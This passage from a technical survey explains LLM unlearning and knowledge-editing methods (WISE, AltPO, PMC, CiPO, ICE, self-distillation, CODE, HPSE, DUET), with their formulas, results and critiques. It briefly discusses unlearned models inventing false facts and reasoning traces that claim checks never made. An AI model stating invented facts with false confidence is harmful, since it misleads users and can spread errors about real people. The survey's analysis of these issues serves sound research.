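WISE reduced Llama2-7B's score on forgotten world facts from about 0.82 to 0.28 in Li and colleagues' test. In Hossain and Kagal's test, the ROUGE score on the forget set was still at least 0.96 with every replacement target, and the edited model still named Carmen Montenegro's genre as historical fiction. Hossain and Kagal explain that the model generated text from its main memory, so the text contained no edits.

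Hossain and Kagal's ROUGE scores, and the part of model utility that depends on them, come from a model whose edits were switched off. WISE's design does not require this, because Wang and colleagues' routing rule applies to any input, including generated text. Li and colleagues used EasyEdit, as Hossain and Kagal did, and saw WISE's refusals in generated replies. The most likely cause is therefore a difference in the version of the code or the way each group ran it.

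The low forget quality reported for WISE is harder to dismiss, because this metric depends on the probabilities of ready-made answers and doesn't require the model to generate anything. WISE's reliability of 0.88 with avoidant answers also suggests that the edits were active in at least some of the scoring. WISE may have made the new answer likely without making the old one less likely than its false alternatives, but the reported scores aren't enough to tell.

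WISE keeps the original matrix, so a better score would not mean that it had removed the fact. Anyone who can switch off the side memory gets the old model back. Removing GRACE's codebook or IKE's prompt also restores the old model, and Maini and colleagues left prompt-based unlearning out of TOFU because it gives no real privacy. WISE, GRACE and IKE could still be useful to a company that controls its model and only lets users send it prompts. If the weights must not contain the fact, only editors that overwrite them, such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, are candidates.

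## Experiments with replacement answers the model writes itself

The replacement answers in these benchmark tests were stock refusals, single words or text by GPT-4, all from outside the model. Researchers have also used generic continuations, invented facts and refusals written by the model they wanted to change, and one method trains the model on its own random samples. Training on these targets generally damages the model less than training it away from the old answer. It is less clear whether the model has to write the targets itself, because few experiments compare its text with equally suitable text from another source.

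### Generic predictions

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7b-chat forget the Harry Potter novels. They explain why penalizing the model for predicting the books' text works badly. When Harry introduces himself with "Hello. My name is", the next word is "Harry", and a penalty on that word would mostly teach the model to forget what "my name is" means. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", lowering the probability of "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the top answer. Training therefore needs a replacement for each word. They chose the *generic prediction*, which is what a model that had not been trained on the books would predict next. Nobody has such a model, so they estimated its predictions in two ways.

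One estimate uses a *reinforced model*, a copy that they trained further on the books. The extra training raises the scores of words that belong to the Harry Potter world, and the size of the rise shows which words to avoid. With $v$ for the list of scores that a model gives to all possible next tokens,

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

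ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers only the token scores that rose in the reinforced model. Eldan and Russinovich set $\alpha$ to 5. Suppose the original model scores "magic" at 6 and "law" at 4 after "Harry Potter studies", and the reinforced model scores them at 7 and 3. The generic score of "magic" is then 6 − 5 × 1 = 1, while "law" stays at 4 and becomes the prediction.

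This fails when the original model already gives "Ron" such a high probability that more training hardly changes the score. If the reinforced model gives "Hermione" a higher probability than "Ron" at some point in the story, the formula has the opposite effect, lowering "Hermione" and making "Ron" more likely.

The other estimate replaces the names. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 distinctive expressions from passages in the books, with an ordinary substitute for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry". The original model's predictions on the translated passage then served as labels for the untranslated one. This trains the model to continue a sentence about Harry as it would continue one about Jon. Because the input still contains the name "Harry", the training weakens the link between Harry and magic without suppressing the name itself. A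 passage in which Harry gives his name would otherwise teach the model that Harry is called Jon, so Eldan and Russinovich left repeated names out of the loss and lowered the scores of substitutes that had already appeared.

To combine the two estimates, they put the predictions for the translated passage, $v_{\text{translated}}$, in place of the baseline:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}})$$

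The highest-scoring token became the label. About 150 training steps were enough, and the final fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the model's pretraining.

After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had dropped from 0.22 to zero. On 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the books, a familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Scores on general benchmarks fell slightly, for example from 0.577 to 0.557 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Both estimates contributed to this result. The reinforced model alone had no effect on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends. Name replacement alone could reach the same familiarity score, but it lowered general benchmark scores more. On WinoGrande, another common-sense test, the score was 0.61 with name replacement alone and about 0.66 with the combination.

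The labels came from the model's own predictions, but the list of names came from GPT-4, which knows the books. Eldan and Russinovich expect non-fiction to be harder to unlearn because it has fewer distinctive names. The model kept some knowledge of the books. It still supplied "Mudblood" as the wizarding world's insult, and later attempts to recover the content found more. The model also began to make things up, describing Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" when asked who he is.

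### Alternate Preference Optimization

Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, made such inventions the explicit target. Their method, AltPO, works with whole answers instead of single words. They showed a Llama-2-7b-chat model that had learned TOFU's invented authors a question with its true answer, and told it to write a plausible answer with different facts. They sampled five alternatives for each question. Training then makes the alternatives more likely and the true answer less likely:

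$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AltPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right] + w_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Here $y_a$ is an alternative answer, $y$ is the true answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The first logarithm inside the brackets measures how much more likely the alternative has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the true answer. The loss falls as the first rises relative to the second. Without the alternative's term, this part of the loss is exactly NPO, so AltPO can be read as NPO with a replacement target. The last term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, weighted by $w_r$.

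Mekala and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the loss to see which ones matter. The table shows their results for forgetting 20 of TOFU's 200 authors. The last column is the share of replies to forget questions that GPT-4o mini judged to be sensible and consistent with the question.

| Training on the forget set | Forget quality | Model utility | Sensible replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the true answer only (NPO) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
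| Stock refusal preferred to the true answer | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Towards alternatives only, ordinary loss | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Towards alternatives only, preference loss | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Both directions, ordinary loss | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| AltPO, alternatives from base Llama-2-7b | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Training towards the alternatives alone kept the model fluent but failed the forgetting test by a wide margin. A model can apparently learn new answers to a question and still rate the true one as more likely than a retrained model would. ReLearn also trains only towards new answers and did well on its own measures, so the failure may be partly due to TOFU's truth ratio, which doesn't depend on the model's replies.

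Training on stock refusals did worse than AltPO in all three columns, although its forget quality of 0.37 is still well above the threshold of 0.05. Its main weakness was that the replies were often incoherent or altered names from the question. Mekala and colleagues attribute this to how much a fixed phrase differs from the model's usual answers, since larger changes to the output need larger changes to the weights. The ranking also depends on the size of the task. When the model had to forget only two authors, GPT-4o mini rated all the replies sensible after training on stock refusals, but only 83% after AltPO.

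The last column favours invented answers because the judge checked whether a reply made sense, not whether it was true, so a coherent but false reply counted as a success. The NPO figure of 0.52 is also uncertain, because the paper's main results list it as 0.20.

Mekala and colleagues used several alternatives per question because a single one could teach the model a false fact that it then repeats with confidence. As the number of alternatives rose from one to ten, the probability that the model gave to its own replies fell from 0.87 to 0.65. Forget quality was 0.06 with one alternative, 0.10 with two, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. All of these values pass the test, and the jump at five and fall at ten suggest that the differences between them shouldn't be taken too seriously.

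The bottom row of the table gives some evidence on whether the model needs to write the target itself. Its alternatives came from base Llama-2-7b, which was never trained on the invented authors, yet they worked about as well as those from the model that was. The base model is also a safer source because it can't reveal true answers it never learned. But the two models are closely related, so this experiment doesn't show whether alternatives in a very different style would work.

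### Refusals written for each question

Li and colleagues had the model write refusals instead of false answers. They had noticed that stock refusals produced replies that were misleading or unrelated to the question, and that did not carry over well to rephrasings. Their remedy, which they call the self-improvement pipeline, adds one step before the edit. The model receives a prompt with an instruction, three worked examples and one forget question. The instruction asks for an answer that shows no knowledge, names the entities in the question and does not mislead. The examples then demonstrate this:

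- **Author of Harry Potter:** the answer apologises for having no knowledge of the author's name.
- **Capital of Singapore:** the answer apologises for not knowing the city.
- **Top-ranked university in the UK:** the answer apologises for being unable to say.

Suppose the answer to forget is "Jane Austen", for the question "Who wrote 'Pride and Prejudice'?" Llama2-7B is given a prompt ending with that question and writes its own target, instead of receiving a stock sentence. The first worked example in the prompt is almost the same question, so a reply that follows it closely would be "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author of Pride and Prejudice." Unlike AltPO's prompt, this one does not include the true answer. But the model has not yet unlearned that answer, and Li and colleagues describe no check that the refusal leaves it out.

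After the model has written a refusal for every forget question, these pairs form a new forget set, and AlphaEdit or WISE edits the model just as with stock refusals. For this question, stock refusals had led to a nonsensical reply after AlphaEdit and a plain refusal after WISE. With self-written refusals, both edited models declined to answer and named the book. One reply was that the model had no access to information about the author. The other was an apology for being unable to provide "information or recommendations" on the novel, although the question was not a request for recommendations.

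The average results are less favourable than this example. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for Llama2-7B with 20 world facts to forget. Lower is better in the first two score columns, and higher is better in the last.

| Editor and target | Forget set | Rephrased forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISE, stock refusal | 0.258 | 0.558 | 0.708 |
| WISE, self-written refusal | 0.458 | 0.483 | 0.762 |
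| AlphaEdit, stock refusal | 0.192 | 0.208 | 0.741 |
| AlphaEdit, self-written refusal | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.696 |

Li and colleagues report that both editors improved on rephrased questions. But WISE became much worse on the original questions, where its score rose from 0.258 to 0.458 (lower is better). The gap between its scores on original and rephrased questions nearly closed, mostly because the model now revealed more answers to the originals. On the combined score, where 2 is ideal, WISE fell from 1.45 to 1.30 and AlphaEdit from 1.55 to 1.52.

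These differences come from very few answers. With 20 questions, one reply that changes from fully wrong to fully right moves the average by 0.05. The improvement on rephrasings therefore equals about one and a half answers for WISE and two for AlphaEdit, and the loss on the original questions equals about four for WISE. Self-written targets didn't help the other editors. GRACE stayed at 0.775 on rephrasings, and ROME and MEMIT still ruined the model.

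### Human ratings of the refusals

Word overlap with the true answer does not measure how good a refusal is, so Li and colleagues also asked 20 people, aged 21 to 32 and with at least a bachelor's degree, to rate the replies from 1 to 5 on two qualities. *Trustworthiness* is high if the reply avoids invented, misleading or harmful content. *Semantic entailment* is high if the refusal keeps a clear connection to the question, for example by naming its subject. The table gives the average scores with stock refusals and, for the two editors, also with self-written ones.

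| Method | Trustworthiness | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| WISE | 3.16, then 2.93 | 2.82, then 3.21 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.88, then 2.01 | 1.89, then 2.12 |
| DPO | 2.56 | 2.38 |
| Gradient difference | 1.55 | 1.73 |

Entailment rose for both editors. This was expected because the model was instructed to name the entities in the question, and the raters rewarded replies that did so. Trustworthiness rose slightly for AlphaEdit and fell for WISE, which still had the highest score. Li and colleagues call the fall an "alignment tax", a loss of trustworthiness that comes with better entailment. AlphaEdit still scored below DPO on both scales, so a tailored target did not make up for AlphaEdit's tendency to produce odd replies.

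Participants first judged whether the model had forgotten the answer, and Li and colleagues included the other two ratings in the averages only when participants said it had. A reply that names Jane Austen therefore lowers neither average. This helps methods that forget unreliably, because their failures are left out.

The rule also makes the before-and-after comparison for WISE hard to interpret. If the raters' verdicts roughly followed ROUGE-1, about 15 of the 20 replies counted with stock refusals and about 11 with self-written ones. If the four replies that dropped out had scored 2 for trustworthiness, removing them would by itself raise the average from 3.16 to 3.58. If they had scored 4.5, the average would fall to 2.67. Both shifts are larger than the reported change of 0.23, so the fall could come from the selection rather than the new targets. A fairer comparison would use only questions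 that the model had forgotten in both versions, or would give leaked answers the lowest score.

Even with better ratings, the experiment would not isolate the effect of having the model write its own refusals. Li and colleagues compare refusals that the model tailored to the question with stock refusals with no specifics. A simple template with a blank for the subject, or refusals written by another model, might produce the same gain in entailment.

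### Partial model collapse

Repeatedly training a model on its own output makes that output less varied, and eventually the model may give the same response every time. Researchers call this model collapse and usually try to avoid it. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) introduces partial model collapse (PMC), a method that causes collapse deliberately, but only for the forget questions.

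A simple model that samples from a few categories shows why collapse removes information. In each round, the model re-estimates the probability of every category from a finite number of its own samples and a fixed set of real examples of the categories it should keep. Sooner or later, a category without real examples gets no samples in a round, so its estimated probability becomes zero and the model never samples it again. The real examples keep the probabilities of the other categories above zero. Scholten and colleagues prove that the probability of all categories without real examples goes to zero in the long run.

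A language model can give an enormous number of answers, and chance alone wouldn't steer it away from the fact. PMC therefore adds a choice. In each round, the current model writes several answers to a forget question, a reward scores them, and the model trains on the winner. Ordinary training on the retain set continues alongside. With $p_t$ for the model's distribution over answers in round $t$, the ideal version is

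$$p_{t+1} = \arg\max_{p}\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\log p(x \mid q)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\log p(\hat x \mid q)]$$

where $q$ is a question, $x$ its answer in the retain set and $\hat x$ the winning sample for a forget question. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retained knowledge counts. The reward is

$$r(x) = 1 - \text{ROUGE-L}(x, y_0)$$

Here $y_0$ is the answer the model gave before unlearning. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, so an answer with no words in common with the original gets the full reward of 1.

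The convergence argument is simplest when the sample with the highest reward always wins, as in the experiments. Let $p$ be the chance that a single sample earns the full reward. The chance that at least one of $n$ samples does is $1-(1-p)^n$. If the model learns the winners' distribution perfectly, this becomes the new $p$. With five samples per question, a chance of 5% grows to 23% after one round, 72% after two and 99.8% after three. Scholten and colleagues consider a more general rule that picks the winner at random, with better odds for higher rewards, and prove that the expected value of $e^{r}$ rises to its maximum and its variance goes to zero. The proof assumes perfect learning and a starting chance above zero, because a model that never produces a high-reward answer cannot be trained on one.

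The theorem guarantees a high reward but not a good answer. An empty reply gets the maximum reward because it shares no words with the original, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct typically learned to end its reply at once on forget questions. Across all the models that Scholten and colleagues tested, the common outcomes were invented facts, gibberish and refusals such as "There is no public information", even though the reward does not specifically favour refusals.

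Unlike gradient ascent, which uses the true answer at every step, PMC doesn't use it as a training target. However, the reward uses the model's original reply as a reference, and that reply usually contains the true answer. The first samples the model trains on may contain it too. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge this about the samples, but argue that the model soon moves away from them.

The PMC experiments used TOFU, with 400 questions to forget, and three models: Phi-1.5, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12b-it. Across 100 combinations of settings for each method, PMC achieved better trade-offs between forgetting and utility than gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and training on stock refusals. This result is partly circular, because forgetting was measured by ROUGE-L against the true answer, which is close to what the reward optimises. Retraining without the 400 questions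 would also not produce a very low score.

Other tests depend less on the reward. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 of the forget questions into multiple-choice questions. After NPO, the correct option was often the least likely one, so someone could find it by picking the option with the lowest probability. PMC left no such pattern. NPO also made words from the forget set less likely in unrelated Wikipedia text, by 0.12 on average, compared with about zero for PMC. When replies were forced to begin with "The answer is:", the model trained on stock refusals leaked much of the old information, and the PMC model leaked less. The researchers left adversarial attacks and retraining on related data to future work.

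The process takes longer than training on a fixed target because the model must keep generating new samples. The Gemma run took about 200 minutes on one H200 GPU. Phi-1.5 needed at least ten samples per question to reach the maximum reward, and with ten, the collapse came only in the eighth pass through the data. In all three models, utility dropped sharply at the collapse and then recovered.

PMC trains the model on answers it generates itself. In *Reveal-and-Release* and *Exclusive Unlearning*, the model instead generates the material to be forgotten. This material replaces the forget set, which could help when nobody has the original data. It does not specify what the model should answer after unlearning, so these methods address a different problem from the one in this section.

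### Answers with a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a forgotten fact can appear in those steps even if the final answer omits it. In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to refuse questions about real people but left the old reasoning in the training examples. The model then answered only 5% of the forget questions correctly, but its reasoning still scored 0.64 for leakage, on a scale where 1 means the reasoning fully reveals the fact.

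CiPO therefore replaces both the answer and the reasoning. The model first sees a question with its true answer and writes a plausible wrong answer that is no longer than the true one. It then receives the question with the wrong answer, labelled as true, and writes reasoning that leads to it. One forget question asks for the name of an author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992. The benchmark's answer is Wei-Jun Chen, an invented author. The model replaced him with "Shun-Lin Kao" and wrote reasoning in which it recalls Kao, confirms his birth date and lists books he supposedly wrote.

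Training begins with a warm-up on these false examples. After that, in each round $t$, the current model answers the forget questions again, and the loss favours the prepared reply $y_c$ over the fresh one, $y_{t-1}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_{t-1}|}\log \pi_\theta(y_{t-1} \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Both replies include their reasoning. Dividing by their lengths keeps long traces from dominating the comparison, and $\gamma$ sets the margin by which the prepared reply should score higher. Two further terms train directly on the false examples and on the retain set. AltPO trains against the same true answer throughout, whereas CiPO trains against the model's current replies, including new ways of leaking the fact. When Li, Chen and Ding kept the rejected replies fixed, forgetting became substantially worse.

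The table shows their results on real people. They selected 260 questions that the model had answered correctly in two earlier rounds and used half as the forget set. Another language model judged the answers and traces.

| Method | Correct on forget set | Leakage in reasoning | Correct on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Refusal, old reasoning kept | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
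| Refusal in place of both | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning that ends in a refusal | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| CiPO | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

CiPO was the only one of these methods that left the retained knowledge intact. The refusals extended to questions that the model should still have answered. But with CiPO the model still answered about a third of the forget questions correctly, so the abstract's description of CiPO as "completely removing knowledge" from the reasoning and the answers is an overstatement. Results were similar for a second model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.34 on the forget set and 0.74 on the retain set.

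On R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with reasoning traces, the refusal methods also reduced the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 0.62 to zero. With CiPO, the model still scored 0.56 to 0.61. The refusals may not be the cause, because gradient difference and NPO, which don't use them, also reduced the score to zero. These methods may have needed gentler training.

Li, Chen and Ding argue that the model's own text works well because it already matches the model's style and vocabulary, and so requires smaller changes to the model. They did not test this by having another model write the text. AltPO's result with base Llama-2-7b suggests that which model writes the text matters less than how well the text matches the model being changed.

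*EtCon* (December 2025) uses a similar idea for ordinary editing. The model writes the reasoning, and the method inserts the new fact, which must come from outside the model when someone is correcting an error. The self-written reasoning could make the edit easier to learn than a bare answer, for the same reason that Li, Chen and Ding give for their traces.

### Invented answers and refusals

Invented answers are closer than refusals to a retrained model's output, at least on TOFU. Mekala and colleagues found that the retrained model gave sensible replies to nearly all questions about authors absent from its training data, and assigned them an average probability of 0.89. The model had learned to answer questions about authors, so it generated invented details for the unfamiliar ones.

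For users, though, an invented answer is usually worse than a refusal. A model that says Harry Potter's best friends are "a talking cat and a dragon" does little harm, but a false birthplace for a real person is a new error about someone who may have asked for privacy. CiPO adds to the danger because its prompt asks for confident reasoning, and in the resulting trace the model claims to have checked facts it invented. *Unlearners Can Lie*, by Gu, Du and colleagues, treats hallucination after unlearning as a problem of honesty. Its definition of honest unlearning requires the model to forget effectively and to stay honest and useful on the knowledge it retains.

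A refusal has a different drawback, since it can reveal that someone removed information. If a model discusses Jane Austen's other novels but refuses to say who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the gap is obvious. The self-written refusals of Li and colleagues make the gap easier to find because they name the subject. This hardly matters for a famous book, but it matters more for a private person, because an outsider could ask about a list of names and look for the one that triggers an unusual refusal. That would suggest that the training data had included that person. Li, Chen and Ding raise this objection to consistent refusals in general. The objection is weaker if the model refuses in the same way when asked about people who were not in its training data, since the refusal then doesn't single anyone out.

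Mekala and colleagues suggest a way to limit the harm from invented answers. Training on several alternatives makes the model less sure of any one of them, so a filter could withhold replies with low confidence. The user would then see a refusal instead of an invented answer, and an outsider could look for the same low confidence.

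## Experiments that train the model to match its own prompted behaviour

The self-written targets so far were texts, which give the model one correct token at each position. The target can instead be the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token. Researchers get these probabilities from a copy of the model, the *prompted teacher*, whose prompt contains extra information, such as a new fact or an instruction to act as if it had never heard of a subject. They then train the model itself, the student, to produce the same probabilities without that information in its prompt.

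### What a distribution adds to a single answer

Suppose we want to edit a model so that it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". The teacher is the original model with the new fact in its prompt. The numbers below are invented next-token probabilities.

| Next token | Original model | Single-answer target | Prompted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseball | 0.01 | 1 | 0.80 |
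| basketball | 0.90 | 0 | 0.04 |
| professional | 0.04 | 0 | 0.08 |
| golf | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| all others | 0.03 | 0 | 0.06 |

Training on a single answer treats "professional" and "golf" as equally wrong. The teacher gives "professional" a higher probability, since "professional baseball" would also be correct, and leaves the probability of "golf" unchanged. The student can therefore learn how to rank all the alternatives from one example.

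The teacher's probabilities also give the student a stopping point. In ordinary training, each step changes a token's score in proportion to the target probability minus the current one. Once the student gives "baseball" the teacher's probability of 0.80, the teacher's target stops pushing it up. The single-answer target keeps pushing even at 0.99, because it sets the probability to exactly 1, which no finite score can produce. An edit often comes with only one example, so nothing else in the data restrains this push. The model can then overfit, for instance by repeating the new answer or giving it in response to unrelated questions.

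The teacher still gives "basketball" a probability of 0.04, because a prompt changes the model's output but not its weights. This hardly matters for an edit, but it is a problem when the goal is to forget "basketball".

### In-Context Editing

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*, introduced an early editing method of this kind, called ICE. Unlike IKE, which leaves the new fact in the prompt permanently, ICE trains it into the weights. Its loss has two terms:

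$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(x^* \mid q) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x \mid c, q)\,\|\,p_\theta(x \mid q)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $x^*$ is the new answer, and $c$ is GPT-4's statement of the new fact. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the answer. The second is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's probabilities without the statement are from its probabilities with it, and is zero only if they match. The first term is needed because the model may not follow the statement in its prompt.

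Both distributions in the second term come from the current model. At each step, ICE holds the prompted distribution fixed as the target and moves the unprompted one towards it, so the target changes as the model learns. If $c$ were empty, the two distributions would be identical and the term would be zero, so any extra information has to come from the prompt. Qi and colleagues prove a related result, that training a model on its own continuations of the correct answer adds nothing to ordinary fine-tuning.

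ICE and fine-tuning of the same five layers both got Llama2-7b-chat to produce every new answer on a set of recent facts. ICE did slightly better on rephrased and related questions (61.0% against 59.3%) and on locality (46.4% against 41.5%). They differed most on the perplexity ratio, a measure of unnatural text, which was 34 for ICE and 71 for fine-tuning (lower is better). ROME and MEMIT produced about 97% of the new answers but scored only 37% on the related questions.

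It is less clear how much the prompted target contributed. On a second set of questions, ZsRE, the statement in the prompt raised the score on related questions from 46.0% to 55.5% when the target changed with the model. When the target came from the original model throughout, the statement made almost no difference (53.3% with it and 53.8% without). The fluency gain was sensitive to $\lambda$. The perplexity ratio on ZsRE was 15.5 at $\lambda = 1$, but 281 at 0.8 and 324 at 1.2, compared with 27 for fine-tuning.

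Qi and colleagues also applied edits one after another and reported that ICE stayed accurate. They tested each edit immediately and didn't retest earlier ones, so they didn't measure whether the edits lasted as more were added.

### Training on the model's own drafts

In practice, ICE trains on text that starts with the correct answer. An edited model may start its reply differently and reach a point that the training never covered. *On-policy self-distillation* deals with this by letting the student write the training text. The student answers a question $x$ without the new information, and the teacher, with the information $c$ in its prompt, gives its own next-token probabilities at every position of that draft. The student then trains towards them:

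$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the draft before position $t$. If the student begins with "He is best known for playing", the teacher gives "baseball" a high probability at that point, and the student learns to continue its own sentence that way.

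In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested this on facts that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could not have known. They collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended, and had GPT-5 write questions and answers about them. The teacher saw the article and a worked answer. The table shows the percentage of correct replies. The strict score requires every detail to be right. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, depend on the articles without mentioning them.

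| Method | Strict score | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91 | 100 |

Self-distillation nearly matched a model that was given the article. But when the teacher was given the article without a worked answer, the strict score dropped to 75%, below ordinary fine-tuning. The method therefore still depended on outside answers, in this case from GPT-5.

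Two other experiments help explain the gain. On a task where the model had to call software tools, the original model solved 42% of the examples, while the teacher, which had a demonstration in its prompt, solved all of them. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a fine-tuned model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26. The gain also depended on the training text, since students trained on this teacher's writing did worse than students trained on their own drafts.

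Self-distillation also depends on how well the teacher uses its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. It took about four times as long as fine-tuning. The student sometimes copied traces of the teacher's prompt, opening a reply with "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss.

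### A causal story in the teacher's prompt

An edited model may state the new fact and then contradict it. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, its answer may begin by placing the tower in Rome and end by placing it in Paris. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, call this self-refutation and argue that it results from inserting a fact without changing the model's related knowledge. When they forced the unedited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin its reply with the new fact, it contradicted itself in 95.6% of cases. The rate fell to 6.6% when the prompt included a story explaining the change, such as a diplomatic agreement to dismantle the tower and rebuild it in Rome.

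The first figure can't establish that all methods that overwrite facts must fail, because the test used an unedited model, which would be expected to correct a false sentence. The effect of the story is more useful, and the CODE method trains that effect into the weights. A teacher with the story in its prompt first writes several alternative lines of reasoning, and the student trains on the one that makes the new answer most likely. After this warm-up, the student writes its own drafts and learns from the teacher's probabilities.

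The table shows results on questions that require two facts, at least one of which was edited. The first number is the percentage of correct answers, and the second is the percentage of self-refutations in a separate test on single facts.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 14.0 / 29.4 | 31.3 / 30.8 |
| CODE | 67.0 / 6.5 | 75.3 / 5.8 |
| CODE without the story | 14.8 / 22.7 | 62.0 / 54.4 |
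| CODE without the warm-up | 12.0 / 0.9 | 31.0 / 45.4 |
| CODE without training on drafts | 5.0 / 21.3 | 11.0 / 11.1 |

On Llama, CODE without the story was hardly better than AlphaEdit, which was never given a story. Most of CODE's advantage there therefore comes from the extra information as well as the training method. On Qwen, distilling the fact alone gave twice AlphaEdit's accuracy but also far more self-refutations. However, when asked why the fact was true, the models edited with the story usually repeated it. That is desirable if the story is true, but an invented story adds a second false belief to the model.

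### Drafts that miss the new fact

Training on drafts has a weakness when the subject is entirely new. In *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) edit models with whole passages, including one about Elvin Penner, a songwriter who has written hits for Taylor Swift and Ed Sheeran. If the training prompt is only a request to introduce Penner, the student has no information about him and may write about a Jamaican musician. The teacher is given the passage, but it can only supply next-token probabilities for the student's draft. If the draft never reaches a point where the singers' names could plausibly come next, the student has few chances to learn them.

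Longer facts make this worse. If the student gives each correct token a probability of 0.1, only one draft in a thousand contains the fact's first three tokens. The later tokens then get almost no training signal, even though the teacher would continue correctly from that point.

The remedy lets the teacher write some of the draft. At each position, let $y^*$ be the teacher's most likely token. The teacher steps in and writes its own token if

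$$\log \pi_T(y^*) - \log \pi_\theta(y^*) > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \pi_T(y^*) > \kappa$$

The first condition finds tokens that the student is about to miss, and the second requires the teacher to be confident. If either condition fails, the student writes the token. The full method, HPSE, also includes ordinary training on the passage. The teacher's share of the tokens fell from 26.8% in the first round to 1.7% within three rounds, as the student learned the facts.

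The next table shows the effect of each part on Qwen2.5-7B. All rows use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The scores are the percentages of correct answers to questions about single facts and to questions that combine several facts.

| Training | Single facts | Combined facts |
|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 73.3 | 32.0 |
| Student's drafts only | 65.4 | 33.3 |
| Student's drafts and passage | 81.7 | 51.3 |
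| Drafts with step-ins only | 82.1 | 52.0 |
| Drafts with step-ins and passage | 83.2 | 54.7 |

Training on drafts alone lowered the score on single facts, as the explanation predicts. But adding the passage to the training recovered most of the loss without any step-ins, and the step-ins then added only 1.5 and 3.4 points. The problem may also be less severe in other settings. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on many specific questions about each article, which probably kept the drafts closer to the facts.

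HPSE scores much lower after many edits in a row. With LoRA on Qwen3-8B, the average of the two scores was 66.4 when Liu and colleagues tested the model after each separate edit, but 10.4 when they made 50 edits in a row and then tested them all. The best of the other editors they tried scored 5.5 in the 50-edit test.

### DUET: unlearning from questions alone

For unlearning, the prompt contains an instruction instead of a fact. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) told Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. With this instruction, the model refused questions about the books and answered most others normally. Anyone who can remove or override the instruction gets the old answers back, so DUET trains the model to behave the same way without it.

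DUET differs from the editing methods in two ways. It uses only the first token of the reply, so the student doesn't need to write a draft. It also compares *logits*, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. With $g^i$ for the logit of token $i$, the loss is

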